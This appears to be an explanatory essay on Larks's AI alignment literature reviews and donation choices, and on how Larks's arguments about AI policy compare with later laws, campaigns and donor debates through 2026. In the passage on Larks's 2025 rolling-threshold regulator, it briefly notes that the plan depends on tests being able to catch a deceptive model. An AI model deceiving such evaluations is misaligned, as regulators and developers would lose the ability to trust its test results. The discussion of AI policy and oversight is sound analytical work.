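### Where Larks gave

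In 2020 Larks planned significant donations to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Larks would "probably" also give to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides staff and services to university groups, and pointed out that this would indirectly support CSER. Larks thought FHI was among the places doing much of the best work, but that extra money was unlikely to help it.

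In 2021 Larks gave only to the Long-Term Future Fund, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as a probable second choice. Many of the best research groups were companies or already had enough money, and others did not disclose enough for Larks to evaluate them.

| Edition | "Politics" passage | Strategy research | Policy organizations | Donations to organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Early pressure for regulation does harm | Fewer pieces changed Larks's mind | GCRI cheap and productive; CSER too eclectic | GCRI, Center for Human-Compatible AI |
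| 2019 | Same conclusion, small edits | Many pieces add little | GCRI given the benefit of the doubt; CSER not focused enough | GCRI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ought, Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | Adds that rules ended nuclear progress | Same as 2019 | FHI strong but not short of money; CSER improved | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Long-Term Future Fund, probably Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
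| 2021 | Same as 2020 | Same as 2019 | GovAI "quite good"; doubts about CSER return; CSET well connected | Long-Term Future Fund |

Larks' donations moved away from policy groups, while the argument about policy stayed the same. GCRI was the only policy group to receive money in these four years, so the shift involved just one small organization. CSET and GovAI were not asking for donations, and the 2021 list doesn't show what Larks would have done if they had been. One commenter asked for a recommendation among the research organizations, in case the funds and support groups were not an option.

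Larks was also stricter with some organizations than with others about disclosure. Larks did not donate to MIRI in 2020 because it had gone years without "tangible evidence". In 2021 Larks donated to the Long-Term Future Fund because it had shared enough in private, although Larks thought its public disclosure had been weak. This resembles Larks's earlier suggestion that a few trusted donors vouch for MIRI's secret work. But in 2021 Larks also told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organization reviewed. When a commenter suggested separating mild conflicts from serious ones, Larks replied that an earlier draft had done something similar, but that another ethical obligation ruled it out.

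In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research program it had started in 2017 and kept largely private had been a disappointment. This gave some support to Larks's caution about secret research. Larks had never given MIRI much credit for the program and saw little reason to change that view.

### Readers on policy

Most of the comments on the two editions are about corrections, technical research or where to donate. Rohin Shah, who edited a weekly AI alignment newsletter, recommended the 2020 edition to anyone who wanted to fund the field and did not discuss its view of politics.

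A few readers wanted more policy work. One comment on the 2020 edition, apparently from someone at the Future of Life Institute, said the group was short of money for policy research that draws on technical expertise. The US Congress had just told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop a framework for assessing AI risks, and the commenter thought it extremely important to get this right. There is no good answer to this in the "Politics" passage, since officials were going to write the framework whether or not researchers agreed, and researchers could only choose whether to help.

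On LessWrong, a reader of the 2021 edition complained that there was "way, way too little research" on government policy over the medium and long term. The reader expected very few government actions to help, and saw this as the reason to look for the ones that would. The reader named GovAI as the only exception. This overlooks CSET, though much of CSET's work was about near-term issues.

The longest response was *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a post by Alex Flint. Flint quoted the passages on politics and strategy in full and basically agreed with both, but his summary doesn't quite match what Larks wrote. Both saw public campaigns as dangerous, yet they drew nearly opposite conclusions about what policy groups should do. Flint concluded that talking directly to policymakers is helpful and that there is little reason to publish AI policy work, since publishing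 would mainly serve broad outreach, which is probably harmful. Larks had called direct attempts to make governments regulate AI research "very adversarial" and had given policy groups credit mainly for what they published.

Flint's assumption about publishing is also doubtful, because few members of the public read papers on antitrust law. The likely readers are officials and other researchers.

Flint disagreed with Larks's view that good research draws in more researchers and so leads to safety. He argued that a bigger field produces more noise, which makes deep work hard for most people, and he was especially worried about attracting people through prestige. This disagreement matters for the case against policy, because Larks was relying on the growth of a safety-minded research community to do what governments would not. In the comments, one reader defended strategy research as a way to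 see the whole field. Flint replied that he thought it important, and that some early work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been extremely useful, but that good strategy research was very hard to do.

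## After 2021: how the arguments compare with later AI policy

Larks's last review appeared in December 2021. In August 2022, Larks announced the end of the series in *Larks's Quick takes* (Larks, 2022) and invited anyone interested to take over. The reviews took much time, and Larks was busy and had "a lot of conflicts of interests now". Larks had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer worried about drifting away.

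The remaining reason was that a small donor no longer seemed to matter much. If big funders already supported a large group, they would give less when others gave more, so the group's total would stay the same. If they had rejected a large group, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. If they had never heard of a small group, Larks probably had not either. One of the two big funders Larks had in mind was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt less than three months later. Nuño Sempere replied that the reviews could now do good by changing the big funders' minds, and suggested hiring a research assistant. Larks did not resume the reviews.

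Larks kept writing about policy, however. Larks raised concerns about a bill on the well-being of future generations in March 2022, and a year later warned that a Windfall Clause for chief executives could worsen the race between AI companies. In January 2025 Larks went much further and designed a regulator. Under the plan in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* (2025), companies register their training plans in advance, and the year then runs as follows:

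1. On January 1 the regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs.
2. Companies submit their new models by June 30. Finishing earlier brings no advantage.
3. The regulator tests the models and approves those that pass for sale on December 31.
4. Alignment researchers study the approved models for a year and develop new tests.

If no model passes, the limit stays where it is until one does.

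This differs greatly from the "Politics" passage, which Larks had last reprinted three years earlier. Larks did not say whether the old argument had been wrong. Larks still had some distrust of regulators, and told a commenter that the plan came from "skepticism about regulatory competence". Larks trusted officials to limit computing power and run existing tests, but not to recognize a new algorithm that needed checking.

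The plan also avoids the 2019 objection that nobody had a safety technique to mandate, because the regulator only has to keep the limit in place until companies can pass its tests. This works only if the tests can catch a deceptive model.

### Laws and expert agreement

Larks had claimed that no useful AI policy would pass until leading researchers agreed. The dates give a mixed answer.

| Date | Event |
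|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign the Statement on AI Risk |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs a milder law, SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for ways to slow AI down |

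The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not endorse any law. Other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, rejected the idea that AI posed this danger.

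European officials proposed the AI Act in 2021, before experts had publicly agreed on AI risk. Larks had criticized this draft for regulating risky uses regardless of how powerful a system was. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models, the strictest of which apply above a threshold of computing power used in training. That threshold came in with the political deal of December 2023, half a year after the expert statement on AI risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended such thresholds as the best measure currently available for identifying models that deserve a closer look. The timing fits Larks's view that expert agreement matters. It also fits the simpler explanation that legislators could no longer ignore general-purpose AI after ChatGPT came out.

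Experts were divided over SB 1047. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, safety protocols and incident reports, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford researcher who had helped start the deep learning boom. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. His objection is nearly the reverse of Larks's complaint about the European draft.

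Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li for a report on frontier models, the most capable ones. SB 53, which built on that report, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require the audits or shutdown capability in SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Researchers still disagreed about extinction when both laws passed. The laws did not need agreement on that because people on both sides could accept more disclosure.

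Larks could still ask whether disclosure laws are useful. Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, called the bills behind them a step in the right direction but "far too weak to prevent extinction". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), came close to conceding Larks' point about acting too early. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been hard to design the right policies before AI's radical effects appeared, so safety advocates had asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on jobs. He thought these were not enough. But Amodei had responded to this difficulty by asking for less, rather than holding off as Larks did, and the transparency laws that passed already require some of the information a stricter regulator would want.

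Events in the fall of 2026 cast doubt on the idea that a lack of agreement among experts was the main obstacle. By then the heads of several leading AI companies wanted limits, and Washington was reluctant. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said their September warnings had run into "political intransigence". In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all appealed on the same day for strict limits. Congress had still not passed any. The White House had, however, endorsed something similar to one of Amodei's proposals, which was to have outside evaluators work within the companies.

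### Who turned against regulation

Larks had also warned that campaigns for regulation would set AI researchers against safety. SB 1047 was a good test of this warning because outside advocates sponsored the bill. The sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to their defeat in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

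The campaign divided AI companies from each other and from some of their own staff. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged the final version good on balance. The sponsors' list of supporters, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024), includes more than 70 academics and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Li's opposition is the kind of reaction Larks feared, but a few months later she was helping to write recommendations for the next law.

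The most determined opposition came from investors and politicians. Longterm Wiki's *AI safety newsletter on Big Tech backing super PAC* describes Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that aimed to influence AI policy through the 2026 elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed the fund. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that none of it go toward electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026).

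In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, in this case rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Amodei denied it. Reid Hoffman, a well-known investor, took the company's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's plan a year later. Some people who want regulation were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

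Larks was therefore right to expect a backlash, but climate change, where industries and voters resisted, turned out to be a better comparison than GM foods.

Many researchers moved the other way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research across the industry. It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown, and the list of signers doesn't show how many colleagues refused. Still, people at the top of the field would be unlikely to sign such a letter if they saw regulation as an attack by ignorant outsiders.

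In 2021, Larks hoped that researchers who cared about safety would adopt safer methods voluntarily, without help from governments. Larks was right that many researchers would come to care. But the letter's signers explained that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, so they turned to the government. Voluntary precautions work less well when they require a company or country to give up its lead.

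Amodei, who had signed the letter, gave more detail in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), and he suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. He still opposed a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

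Two outside experts, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doubted parts of the letter. They found it unclear how much automated research would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be, but still thought some policy preparation was justified.

None of this can show what would have happened if advocates had pushed more or less after 2021. Researchers may have changed their minds because of the campaigns, despite them, or because they saw what their own models could do.

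### Tracing one law

Larks also worried that donors cannot check claims of policy influence. SB 53 is a fair test of this concern because California's lawmaking leaves many written records.

Some of the credit is easy to assign because California bills have named sponsors, the groups that bring a bill to a legislator or work with the legislator to pass it. Dickens credited Encode, an advocacy group, with co-sponsoring both SB 1047 and SB 53. He had also written in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that the Center for AI Safety drafted the original version of SB 1047. A donor to either group can see that it worked on a bill, which is far more than Larks could see of most lobbying in 2018.

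Ideas are harder to trace. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. GovAI, one of the policy groups Larks reviewed, published Heim and Koessler's defense of such thresholds in May 2024, and a year later the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended that paper to California's expert group. In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI (2025) also urged that the definitions be quick and easy to update. The final law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

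President Biden had already used the same number in an executive order in October 2023, and SB 1047 contained it in February 2024, so it cannot have come from the GovAI paper, though an annual report could easily present the match as a success. When the institute preferred a threshold based on computing power to one based on the developer, it was agreeing with the experts' draft. The comments may have helped keep the idea in the law, or the law might have looked the same without them. GovAI's researchers may also have persuaded officials earlier in private, but a donor cannot look up those conversations.

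The documents also don't show how much SB 53 reduces existential risk. Even if Encode proves that it helped pass the law, a donor who thinks disclosure changes little will still have no reason to give.

### Donors who fund policy anyway

Dickens had much the same trouble as Larks in judging policy groups but came to the opposite decision. In 2024 he spent an hour or two on each of a long list of them, and he would not give to a group if he couldn't work out what it did. He conceded that this was unfair, since a group that writes about its work has less time to do it. For the Center for Long-Term Resilience, he concentrated on its reports because they were easier to assess, an approach roughly like Larks's rule of counting papers. He thought the two reports he discussed were not good. Larks had praised the same organization in 2021 for its skill with officials. They were judging it on different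 evidence, and neither could measure its influence.

Dickens liked the Center for AI Policy much better because it had written model legislation with concrete rules, such as permits for the most advanced systems. Donors could check these proposals line by line, but they could not tell from them whether the organization would last. It has since closed, partly because of its own hiring mistakes and partly because funders were reluctant to support advocacy.

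Dickens differs from Larks mainly in his pessimism about technical research. He guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that people would spend about $1 billion. A donation matters only if total spending ends up close to the amount needed, as a vote matters only in a tie. Because both guesses were extremely uncertain, the chance of spending ending up that close was small but not negligible. Using numbers he described as made up, he estimated that a donation to policy was about three times as cost-effective as one to research. The ratio rose above a thousand with more pessimistic inputs and fell below one if alignment had close to an even chance of being solved without government help. Dickens admitted that he had chosen policy before building the model.

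Ben Pace had also doubted in 2018 that anyone would find a technical solution, but he took this as a reason to avoid policy. He saw little use in good oversight without a safe design to oversee, whereas Dickens wants governments to ban superintelligent AI until someone has such a design. A ban doesn't require a technical solution that governments could mandate, so it also answers Larks's technical objection, but this doesn't make a ban easier to pass.

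In 2025 Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns. He still thought political advocacy was better in the abstract, but most of the evidence for it came from the people doing it, and he did not trust them to evaluate themselves. Protests had support from outside research, but the good studies covered nationwide protests, and he was less confident about small ones like PauseAI's. He was also unsure how important the early successes of the group's lobbyist were. His decision therefore rested more on the evidence for protests in general than on PauseAI US's own record. Larks considered similar public campaigning harmful on average.

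Other donors have also shifted toward policy. One reader told Dickens that 70% of the nearly $30,000 they had given over the past year went to policy groups, largely because of his posts. *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges donors to move money from research charities to political groups, even though they lose the tax deduction. A deductible gift of $1 million costs an American in the top tax bracket about $650,000, so for the same money they could give a political group only $650,000. The argument for giving to political groups anyway is that large foundations avoid them to protect their own reputations, and the law limits how much one person can give to some political funds. If so, small donors still have an advantage in politics, which Larks, when ending the series, thought they had lost everywhere.
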